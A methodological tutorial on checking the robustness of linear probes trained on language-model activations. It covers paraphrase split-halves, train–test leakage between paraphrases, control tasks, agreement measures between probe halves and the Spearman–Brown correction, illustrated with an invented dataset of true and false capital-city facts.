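# Robustness checks for probe results: paraphrase split-halves, seed variance and interval bands

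## What a probe result claims and what can change it

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry a given piece of information. The information might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, dates the earliest such studies to 2015. Researchers now also use probes to audit models and to catch unwanted behaviour early.

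A probe experiment usually produces one number, such as 85% accuracy on texts not used in training. The conclusions that number supports depend on how the researcher got it, but researchers rarely report several of the choices involved alongside it.

### From a text to a score

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the process as a running sum. At every layer an attention module, which moves information between token positions, adds its output to the list, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately, adds its own:

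h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the activation vector at a single token position after layer ℓ. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors, not counting the input embeddings.

Most probes take one vector per text, so the researcher picks a layer and either picks a token position or averages over positions. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), for example, used the final token of each prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer.

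A linear probe turns the vector h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The probe learns the weights w and the offset b, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that p is high for training texts with label 1 and low for those with label 0. The vector w is the probe direction. Moving an activation changes its score only if the move has a component along w. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other also gives a direction, without fitting a classifier. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) builds this mean-difference direction from a model's passing and failing attempts at problems and scores an attempt by its projection onto the direction.

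The probe's result is its accuracy or AUROC on held-out texts. Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe puts on the correct side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Four of the six fall on the correct side of 0.5, so the accuracy is 0.67. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Raising b would raise all six scores and could lower the accuracy, but it would not change the ranking or the AUROC.

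### Three claims behind one score

People use a probe's good held-out score to support three claims. The weakest is that the label can be decoded, meaning that some linear function of the activations predicts it on new texts from the same source. A stronger claim is that the probe tracks what a text says rather than how it is worded. The strongest is that the probe's direction is the representation of the concept that the model itself uses in its computation.

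A probe's score is direct evidence about decodability, but it needs a point of comparison. Belinkov asks what to make of a probe score of 87.8, and notes that classifiers trained on a randomised version of the model can already recover a good deal of information.

The score is weak evidence for the content claim, and a short algebraic example from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why. The example uses a target T and a nuisance N, an attribute distinct from the target but possibly correlated with it. Both are 0 or 1. One score is s₁ = T, and another is s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the four kinds of text score as follows.

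| Target T | Nuisance N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every text with T = 1 above every text with T = 0, so both have an AUROC of exactly 1. But s₂ changes whenever the nuisance changes and the target stays fixed. Adding more test data of the same kind would never make their AUROCs differ.

Real probes behave like s₂ often enough to matter. In one of Klein's experiments, the target was negative sentiment in Amazon reviews and the nuisance was a feature of wording, whether the writer used the first person. Klein resampled the training reviews so that first-person use matched the label 90% of the time. For probes on Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent AUROC, adding or removing a first-person reference shifted the sentiment score by 11% to 22% of the gap between the two classes. First-person use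 is almost unrelated to sentiment in natural reviews, so the probes had learned the link from their training sample. When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

The rival explanation can also lie outside the text. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token. On GPT-2, the probe's correlation with the model's error was 0.514, but it dropped to 0.289 once Carmichael controlled for the model's output confidence and the size of the activation vector. Much of the raw signal was information already available from the output.

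The representation claim needs a different kind of evidence. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, and a held-out score measures only prediction. To test causal relevance, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove the direction, and check whether behaviour changes. The results are mixed. Belinkov describes one experiment in which adjusting activations with a probe for subject–verb agreement improved the model's handling of agreement, and another in which removing highly decodable properties did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much. Even a successful intervention does not show that the direction is the only one that would have worked, or that it captures everything the model does with the concept.

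A probe's accuracy does not identify a unique direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a model's failures on medical questions into three kinds using two methods, probe weights and contrasts between groups of activations. The methods reached 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, compared with about 35% for a random control, but their vectors pointed in clearly different directions. The two methods can't both have found *the* model's representation, and the accuracies give no reason to prefer one.

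### What control tasks test

The best-known check on a probe score addresses a different concern, that the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train the probe on those labels too. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

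On part-of-speech tagging with activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

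*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to current models. It probed states along a chain of reasoning and, because success rates differ between earlier and later positions, shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone could not explain their scores.

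*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike natural language because their ideal solver is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to apply the word-level design to properties of whole sentences.

A more basic gap for the content claim is that control tasks measure memorising, so they do not catch a probe that generalises well from the wrong cue. If most false statements in a training set contain the word "not", a probe that detects "not" will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and its selectivity will be high.

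### What could have been different

Six choices stand behind almost any probe score, and a researcher could reasonably have made each of them otherwise.

A probe's score depends partly on which items it contains. Fifty facts about geography are a sample from a much larger stock, and a different fifty would have given a somewhat different score.

The wording of the prompts can also change a probe result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being tested. The usual method contrasts prompts that announce a test with prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël kept the task text byte-identical and changed only the phrasing of the ordinary-use prompts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and log model size went from +0.94 to −0.82, so a researcher could have reported either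 trend by choosing the phrasing. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but Noël found that the trend for a given phrasing largely reproduced on separate halves of the test items.

The probe seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. How much the seed matters depends on the training procedure.

The train/test split decides which examples the probe learns from. If one version of a fact is in the training set and a paraphrase of it is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the fact. The study of malice and virtue guarded against this by grouping its texts by event, so that no event appeared in both sets.

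The choice of layer can change a probe's result a great deal or hardly at all. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that the AUROC of probes on Qwen2.5 fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 and reached 0.975 at layer 22, while in three other model families the results were much the same across layers. Many studies test all the layers and report the best one. If they choose that layer using the same texts that supply the final score, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports doing, the score will tend to overstate the probe's performance.

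Token position is the last of the six factors. Researchers probe the final token, the average over all tokens, or the token just after an instruction, and these choices can give different results.

### Reliability and validity, replicates and protocols

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that would reappear on repetition, from validity, which is whether the measurement tracks what it is said to track. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. Similarly, the probe that detects "not" may get almost the same score after every retraining, but it still doesn't measure truth.

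Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, write the reliability of a single measurement as

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true values across the things measured and σ² is the variance of the noise that each repetition adds. If the average scores of different facts vary with τ² = 0.03, and retraining adds noise with σ² = 0.01, reliability is 0.75.

The formula doesn't define what counts as a repetition. Li and Ni distinguish replicates from protocols. A replicate is one instance of a source of variation that the result averages over, and a protocol is a setting specified in the result. Different phrasings of the instructions are replicates, provided that any one of them could stand in for another, because nobody reports "accuracy with the third phrasing of the instructions". The number of solved examples in the prompt is a protocol, because people report "two-shot accuracy"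 when the prompt contains two, so each number needs its own result.

Averaging results across different protocols can hide a finding. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Li and Ni found Llama-3.2-3B ahead of Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples and behind by 16.6 points with two. The average puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and doesn't show the reversal. Keeping two protocols separate when they agree loses only some statistical power, so Li and Ni advise treating doubtful cases as separate protocols.

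A typical probe result is reported as "accuracy at layer 18, final token". Layer and position are then protocols, because the claim is limited to the stated values. The contents, wording, probe seed and split are not specified, so a reader will assume the number holds across them. That makes them replicates, even if nobody varied them.

### An invented dataset

The worked examples all use one invented dataset. It has 100 contents, each a simple fact, with 50 for training and 50 for testing. Each content has a true and a false version ("The capital of Peru is Lima", "The capital of Peru is Quito"), and each version has six wordings, such as "Peru has Lima as its capital" for the true one. The test set has 50 × 2 × 6 = 600 texts, half of them true, and the training set is the same size. A linear probe at a specified layer and token position labels 510 of the 600 test texts correctly, an accuracy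 of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Very different probes could produce those 510 correct answers and the same accuracy of 0.85. One might get 85 of the 100 texts right in every wording. Another might get every text right in four wordings but only 55 of 100 in each of the other two, which is barely better than chance. A third might get all twelve texts right for 42 of the facts, six of twelve for one more, and none for the remaining seven.

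## Building the two halves from paraphrases

A paraphrase split-half tests whether a probe that succeeds on all six wordings has learned one thing or several. The researcher trains one probe on some of the wordings and another on the rest, then checks how closely their results match. Counting correct answers separately for each wording would reveal a probe that fails on two of the six, but it wouldn't answer this question, because a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, enough to combine one cue that works for "The capital of Peru is Lima" with another that works for "Peru has Lima as its capital".

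### Alternate forms of a test

The method comes from educational and psychological testing. To find out how much a maths score depends on the particular questions, a school can give the same students two versions of the test. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, recommend writing the questions in pairs that match in skill and difficulty, then putting one of each pair in each version. Such versions are called alternate forms. In their example, 199 eighth-grade students took two 30-question maths tests. One student scored 5 on one and 16 on the other, and across all students the scores correlated at 0.63. Scores on two vocabulary tests taken by the same students correlated at 0.86.

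When students take two forms of a test within a short time, the correlation between their scores is called the coefficient of equivalence (Lee and Harris, 2025, *Reliability in Educational Measurement*). Two full tests take twice as long, so Spearman (1910) and Brown (1910) worked out how to estimate reliability from a single test by correlating its two halves. Lee and Harris call this a somewhat contrived repetition because it relies on strong assumptions about how alike the halves are.

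In the probe version, a set of wordings is like a test form, and the texts that the probe scores are like the students. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a school marks both forms in the same way, whereas the researcher fits a new probe on each half and so compares two measuring instruments.

Comparing two halves doesn't reveal an irrelevant advantage that affects both, whether the halves come from a student's test or a probe's paraphrases. Traub and Rowley point out that a student with good test-taking skills may score consistently high, and the theory treats that advantage as part of the student's true score. Similarly, a cue that appears in every wording can raise a probe's score on both halves.

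### Writing the paraphrase families

The researcher chooses the contents first because they set the scope of the result. If all 100 facts are about capitals, agreement between the halves doesn't show whether the result holds for chemistry. The researcher should also choose the test contents at this stage, so that every later paraphrase of a fact stays on the same side of the train-test split as that fact. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes this split with a stable hash, a fixed function that uses an identifier, such as a question's ID, to assign each item to a side. A random shuffle with a fixed seed is less safe because adding new items reassigns the old ones without warning.

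Next the researcher writes the families, each of which applies one rewording rule to all the contents so that no wording appears only with certain facts. The simplest method is to use templates with slots for the changing words. Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, built more than 300,000 sentences from three template families. The source of variation in these sentences is known exactly, but Bedratyuk warns against treating them as a natural paraphrase corpus.

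The main kinds of rewording differ in how much of the surface they change and how easily they damage the meaning.

| Kind | "The capital of Peru is Lima" becomes | Change to the surface | Risk to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added prefix | "To be precise, the capital of Peru is Lima" | Small: the original sentence survives whole | Very low |
| Synonym | "The seat of government of Peru is Lima" | One word or phrase | Moderate: near-synonyms come apart for some contents |
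| Changed syntax | "Lima is the capital of Peru" | Word order, with few new words | Low for simple facts, higher with negation or words like "all" |
| Back-translation | "Peru's capital city is Lima" | Unpredictable, sometimes none | Moderate: errors are hard to foresee |
| Free rewriting | "Anyone looking for Peru's capital will find it in Lima" | Largest | High |

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used prefixes, including "To be precise" and "Simply put", to check whether a probe for correct answers was following answer style. This is a mild test because a prefix leaves the final word in place, so the activation at the final token changes mainly through what attention brings in from the prefix. Changing the syntax can be far more disruptive, even when the edit looks just as small. Rewording "The capital of Peru is Lima" as "Lima is the capital of Peru" changes the final word, so a probe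 on the final token reads the activation at "Peru" instead of "Lima". Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, used synonyms, changed syntax and back-translation as three levels of rewording, which can show whether a probe still works under one level but not another.

Paraphrases that change more of the wording and syntax also tend to carry a higher risk of changing the meaning. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems and compared them with 7,295 from automatic systems. On abductive reasoning problems, where the task is to pick the likelier explanation, the human paraphrases scored 35.3 for change in vocabulary and 26.8 for change in syntax, against 25.0 and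 20.3 for the automatic ones. The human paraphrases were also less similar in meaning to the originals, scoring 64.0 against 74.3. The pattern was the same in all four datasets, even though every paraphrase in the comparison had passed a human check.

Another measure of surface change is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used it to put typos, unusual word order and translation on one scale. Translation into French or Spanish replaced nearly all the words without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity and the number of changed words can give different distances. A researcher who claims that two families are far apart should therefore state which distance they mean.

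### Checking that meaning and label survive

A paraphrase rule that keeps one sentence true can make another false. Replacing "capital" with "seat of government" keeps "The capital of Peru is Lima" true, but it makes "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam" false, because the Dutch seat of government is The Hague. The false paraphrase would still have the label "true", so someone has to check the individual texts as well as the rule.

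How strict the check should be depends on the label. Srikanth and colleagues required a paraphrase to keep the label, avoid contradicting the context and fit the situation described. By that standard, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". They rejected a paraphrase that changed skateboarders adjusting their wheels to skateboarders waxing their boards. An added detail like the coupon is harmless when the label depends on the outline of a situation, but risky when the label is truth, because the detail may be false.

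One of the three authors read every paraphrase. On a sample of 100, four people reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Haller and colleagues also tried models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, but found them too strict. Automatic checks may do better where the paraphrases must be exact equivalents, but they note that it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that keep the meaning but differ greatly from the original.

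A bad result is ambiguous if no one has checked that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. Zolfaghari describes the three rewording levels without mentioning such a check, so some of a probe's failures on the reworded questions could come from questions whose meaning had changed. The risk is greatest for results that depend on the worst paraphrase. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such results as sensitive to low-quality rewordings.

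If a wording fails for the Netherlands, the researcher can rewrite it for every fact or drop the Netherlands from every family. Deleting only the bad sentence would leave the families covering different facts. The researcher should also finish checking the paraphrases before anyone sees the probe's scores, or they will be tempted to find fault mainly with the ones the probe got wrong.

### Balancing length and label

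Each family needs the same number of true and false texts. If four-fifths of the sentences beginning "It is a fact that" are true, the probe can predict the label from the opening. It can also use length as a shortcut if true sentences are longer on average. Length should be similar across the two halves as well, because a difference could make the two probes differ for a reason that has little to do with phrasing.

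Zolfaghari tested for the shortcut by predicting the label from length alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.487 to 0.522, close to chance. Predicting it from variety of vocabulary gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.577 to 0.591. As a further check, Zolfaghari sorted the texts into 20 length bins and drew samples matched on length.

Balancing the features a researcher thinks of can leave others unbalanced. In a creative-writing dataset from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, the builders had balanced length and removed duplicates but missed a standard message posted by a moderator bot. A list of the three-word sequences most typical of each class would have revealed it. In a caption dataset, the two classes came from different sources, and a probe reached an AUROC of 0.996, which fell to 0.730 once both classes had the same formatting.

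A broader test is to train a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur in a text, and score it on held-out contents. Noël found that such a classifier reached 0.993 on the set used to score the test-awareness directions, so a high probe score there was weak evidence of anything deeper than word choice. In the invented dataset, the classifier should score near 0.5 on new facts, because word counts don't show whether Lima belongs with Peru.

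This work has to come before the split. If the cities in the false statements have longer names than those in the true ones, all six families contain that shortcut, and both probes can learn it however the researcher divides the families.

### Assigning the families and fitting the probes

Six families can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. The division can be random or matched, a distinction Lord (1955) drew for parallel test forms in *Estimating Test Reliability*. Random assignment is suited to estimating what would happen with a different draw of wordings. Matched assignment pairs up similar families and puts one of each pair in each half, which leaves only four possible divisions. Matching makes the halves more alike and will usually raise the agreement between them, so a report should state which method it used. Even careful matching won't make the halves equivalent. Lord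 (1964), in *Rigorously and Nonrigorously Parallel Test Forms*, observed that test forms used interchangeably are never strictly parallel in practice, despite all efforts.

Some families should not be separated. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on building a text corpus from authored phrases, keeps two phrases on the same side of the split whenever one contains the other, because a search for exact duplicates would miss the overlap. By that rule, a plain family and its "To be precise" version belong in the same half. If they were separated, the two halves would agree because their wording differs by only a few words.

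The researcher then fits one probe on each half, using the same layer, token position and training settings. For each probe, any rescaling of the activations uses only the training texts in that probe's half. Both probes score the same test texts, and the researcher compares the probes' scores, predictions or directions.

With six families, it is practical to repeat this for all ten divisions and report the average and the range. A wide range means that the agreement depends on which wordings were grouped together. The ten results are not independent because they reuse the same families and facts, so similar results across them are much weaker evidence than similar results from ten new sets of wordings would be.

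### What each split can show

Two halves can share facts as well as wording. The effect of each can be measured separately by dividing the 50 training facts into two groups of 25 and the six wordings into two groups of three. Each combination of a fact group and a wording group contains 25 × 2 × 3 = 150 texts, so all the comparisons below use training sets of equal size.

| Split | One half | Other half | What high agreement can show |
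|---|---|---|---|
| Different contents, same wording | Facts 1–25, wordings 1–3 | Facts 26–50, wordings 1–3 | The result doesn't depend on which facts the probe saw; it may depend on these wordings |
| Same contents, different wording | Facts 1–25, wordings 1–3 | Facts 1–25, wordings 4–6 | The result doesn't depend on which wordings the probe saw; it may depend on these facts |
| Different contents, different wording | Facts 1–25, wordings 1–3 | Facts 26–50, wordings 4–6 | The result survives a change of both; a cue present throughout the data could still explain it |
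| Random split of texts | 150 texts at random | 150 others at random | Little, because the halves share nearly all the facts and all the wordings |

Using the same facts in both halves inflates agreement between the probes because a small sample of facts has accidental regularities. Suppose that in facts 1–25, the cities in the true statements happen to be larger than those in the false ones. A probe can then do well in training by following city size. Paraphrasing leaves the cities unchanged, so both probes learn to use size and score new texts alike. Facts 26–50 may not have this pattern, in which case training on them would not favor city size.

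Some invented shares show how large the effect can be. Let half of the variance in a probe's test scores come from something that every probe would learn, 20% from the facts it trained on, 20% from the wordings and 10% from everything else. If these parts are independent, two probes' scores correlate by the share that they have in common:

- same wording, different contents: 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7
- same contents, different wording: 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7
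- both different: 0.5
- random split: about 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9

A researcher who ran only the same-contents split would report 0.7 and attribute all of it to robustness to wording. Comparing the 0.7 with the 0.5 shows how much of it came from the shared facts.

Natural texts rarely allow such a clean grid. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits sentiment texts by topic, but each author wrote a separate block of topics, so the halves may also differ in writing style.

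### Leakage between paraphrases

The random split causes a second problem when researchers also use it to divide the texts into training and test sets. Suppose a coin flip assigns each of the 1,200 texts in the invented dataset to one set or the other. Every test text has five paraphrases with the same label, and the chance that all five are also in the test set is 1 in 32. About 97% of the test texts therefore have a paraphrase in training, so the probe could get most of its score by recognising facts it saw in training.

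*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. An MLP probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random and 0.765 when all the questions about a person stayed together. Another method fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. The grouped figures came from cross-validation and the random ones from a single test set, so grouping may not account for the whole difference.

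Leakage can also push a score below chance. In the data behind *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example has two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in training and the other in the test set, and the probe gave the test version the training version's label, which was wrong. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised accuracy at layer 8 from 0.244 to 0.56.

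*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both effects from one set of paired replies. One probe trained on the differences between the two replies' activations, each included with its original sign and with its sign reversed. The test set contained sign-reversed copies of training examples, and the probe scored 84.5%. Another probe judged single replies and scored 21.75%; 74% of its test replies had their opposite-labelled partner in training. Fact datasets with true and false versions can show both effects at once, because a test sentence can have both same-label paraphrases and an opposite-label version in training. The effects can then partly cancel and leave an unremarkable score.

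Grouping sometimes makes little difference to the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a base problem together and got AUROCs within 0.003 of those from an ordinary split, across five models. In Zolfaghari's main experiment, grouping lowered the score by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.0192 at worst. But the only way to find out is to run the grouped version, and once those results exist there is little reason to report the others. A split is correctly grouped if no content has texts on both sides, which is simple to check by counting.

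### Keeping the wording and changing the content

A probe that gives every text the same score passes any paraphrase test. The complementary test catches such a probe by changing the content so that the label changes, while keeping the rest of the wording fixed. For example, when "The capital of Peru is Lima" becomes "The capital of Peru is Quito", a probe that tracks truth should give a lower score.

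An edit that changes a statement's truth should change as little else as possible. Haller and colleagues used software to negate statements, which comes close to this. Negation adds a word, though, so the test also needs false affirmative statements and true negative ones, or a probe that only detects "not" will pass. Swapping one city for another avoids this problem. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) proposes probing with pairs of sentences that differ by a single operation, such as a change to the passive or a negation. The passive pairs would suit a paraphrase test, while the negated pairs would suit the complementary test, in which the truth changes.

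When the label applies to a pair of sentences, the researcher can match word overlap between the classes directly. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) probed for whether two sentences mean the same thing, using paraphrases and non-paraphrases with equal overlap. On the final English test set, overlap alone predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.47 to 0.55. The study also replaced one sentence of each pair with an unrelated one, which would not change the output of a probe that responds only to the presence of two sentences.

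The invented dataset already contains the edited texts, since its 50 test facts in six wordings make 300 true–false pairs. The result is the share of pairs in which the probe scores the true version higher, where chance is 50%. Counting changed answers without regard to direction would be misleading. The probe that got 42 facts entirely right and seven entirely wrong changes its answer between the true and false versions of all 49 in every wording, but for seven of them it changes in the wrong direction. A probe that tracks how well known a city is could behave like this, because it would score Sydney above Canberra as the capital of Australia in all six wordings.

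## Measuring agreement between the halves

A paraphrase split-half produces two probes. In the invented dataset, probe A is trained on wordings 1–3 and probe B on wordings 4–6, and both can score all 600 test texts. Researchers can compare them in four ways, and the probes can look similar on one measure and very different on another.

| Measure | What it compares | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across wordings | Probe A's accuracy on wordings 4–6 with probe B's | The probe will have to work on texts phrased in new ways |
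| Correlation of scores | The two scores for each test text | People will rank texts by score or watch how the score moves |
| Identical predictions | The two yes-or-no answers for each test text | Each answer leads to a decision about that text |
| Cosine between directions | The two weight vectors, without any test texts | Someone will interpret the direction or add it to the model's activations |

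### Accuracy on the other half's wordings

Suppose probe A, trained on wordings 1–3, gets 0.86 accuracy on new facts in those wordings and 0.79 on the same facts in wordings 4–6. The seven-point drop could mean that A learned something tied to its own wordings, or that wordings 4–6 are harder for any probe. Testing probe B, which was trained on wordings 4–6, on the same facts in those wordings helps distinguish these explanations. If B gets 0.80, A is only one point worse for having been trained on different wordings, but if B gets 0.90, A is eleven points worse. The comparison should run in both directions, since B may do badly on wordings 1–3 even when A does well on wordings 4–6.

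Accuracy can also drop because of the threshold alone, if wordings 4–6 raise every score by the same amount. This shift doesn't change the AUROC. When accuracy falls but AUROC holds, a few labelled examples in the new wordings may therefore be enough to choose a better threshold. When AUROC falls too, changing the threshold won't restore the lost ranking.

### Correlation between the scores

Probes A and B each score every test text, and the correlation between their scores shows how similarly they order and space the texts. The score w·h + b works better here than the probability p because the logistic function squeezes confident scores together near 0 and 1.

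The labels alone can produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose each probe's score is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, plus a normally distributed error with a variance of 1. Each probe is then right 84% of the time, about as often as the probe in the invented dataset. With equal numbers of true and false texts, the labels add a variance of 1 to the scores and the errors add another 1. If the two probes' errors correlate at ρ, their scores correlate at

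r = (1 + ρ) / 2

so two probes with completely unrelated errors still reach 0.5. Computing the correlation separately among the true texts and among the false ones removes the effect of the labels and gives ρ directly.

Researchers can run the same check on a quantity derived from the probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) split the training sentences of a part-of-speech task into two halves of about 88,000 words each and fitted probes on both at every layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Each probe's weights defined a subspace, which was used to calculate a curve called Concept Energy. The curves from the two halves had a median rank correlation of 0.93, so they depended little on which sentences were used to train the probe. They could still depend on wording, because an ordinary split leaves similar phrasing in both halves.

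### Rate of identical predictions

Two probes can be equally accurate and still disagree about many texts. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found a similar effect in whole language models when they put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, gpt-4.1's average accuracy stayed the same to one decimal place, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 19.7 points.

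Zhang and colleagues already subtracted an estimate of sampling noise from those figures. They got it by resampling answers that the model had given without the made-up words and measuring how much change appeared by chance. The equivalent for probes is to compare two probes trained on different facts in the same wordings.

The raw rate of identical predictions can be misleading because accurate probes have to agree often. Two probes that are each 85% accurate must give the same answer on at least 70% of the texts, whatever they have learned. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives Cohen's kappa as a correction for chance:

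κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each probe answered at random but used each label as often as it does now. When each probe answers "true" half the time, p_e is 0.5, and independent errors give κ = 0.49. This apparently moderate agreement comes entirely from both probes being right most of the time.

The share of A's errors that B repeats is often more informative than overall agreement. With independent errors it would be 15%. If B repeats 60% of A's errors, agreement rises only from 74.5% to 88%, but the probes clearly share a weakness, perhaps because both judge by how famous a city is.

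### Cosine between the directions

The cosine of the angle between two probe directions is

cos θ = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

The cosine similarity between the two halves' probe directions is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size (1/√4096), so a cosine of 0.35 is far above chance even though the angle is about 70°. But random directions are a lenient baseline, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Shuffling the labels within each half and refitting the probes gives a stricter baseline.

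Both directions must be in the same coordinates. If the researcher rescaled the activations separately for each probe before training, they should divide each weight by that probe's standard deviation for the coordinate before computing the cosine, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* did. The cosine does not use the offset b.

A high cosine between halves can reflect the wrong property. The same study compared sentiment directions from separate halves of a set of Yoruba topics. At layer 2 of AfroLlama, with token averaging, the two directions had a cosine of 0.943. But the sentiment direction was mostly a length direction, since it had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long texts from short ones. The study excluded any layer where this absolute cosine reached 0.15, which ruled out every layer of AfroLlama on Yoruba.

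The correlation between two probes' scores is closely related to the cosine between their directions:

r = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The correlation between the two probes' scores equals the cosine between their directions if the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, if the probes differ along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, the cosine is lower but the scores barely change. A low cosine is therefore a poor reason to distrust a probe used only for scoring. It matters much more if the direction will be used to steer the model, and the cosine can depend on how the direction was found. For English sentiment in Gemma 4 E2B at the final token, the halves had a cosine of 0.516 with probe weights and 0.858 with mean differences.

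### The Spearman–Brown correction

Each probe in a split-half uses only half of the data, so its result is noisier than one from all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula takes the correlation r between the halves and estimates the reliability at full size:

r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

If each half has signal variance τ² and noise variance σ², the correlation between the halves is r = τ² / (τ² + σ²). Averaging the two halves leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise variance to σ²/2, so the reliability of the average is τ² / (τ² + σ²/2) = 2r / (1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.60 between the halves gives a reliability of 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75 for their average. For an average of K parts, the reliability is Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

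This reasoning assumes that both halves carry the same signal and that their noise is independent and has equal variance. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when such assumptions fail in brain recordings, where researchers repeat a stimulus and split the repetitions into halves. If the response itself differs between repetitions, the method underestimates how well a model could predict the average response, though less so with more repetitions. If the repetitions share noise, the method overestimates this, because it counts the shared noise as signal. It also tends to overestimate when the signal is weak and the recording short, because it sets negative estimates to zero but keeps the positive ones that are too high by chance.

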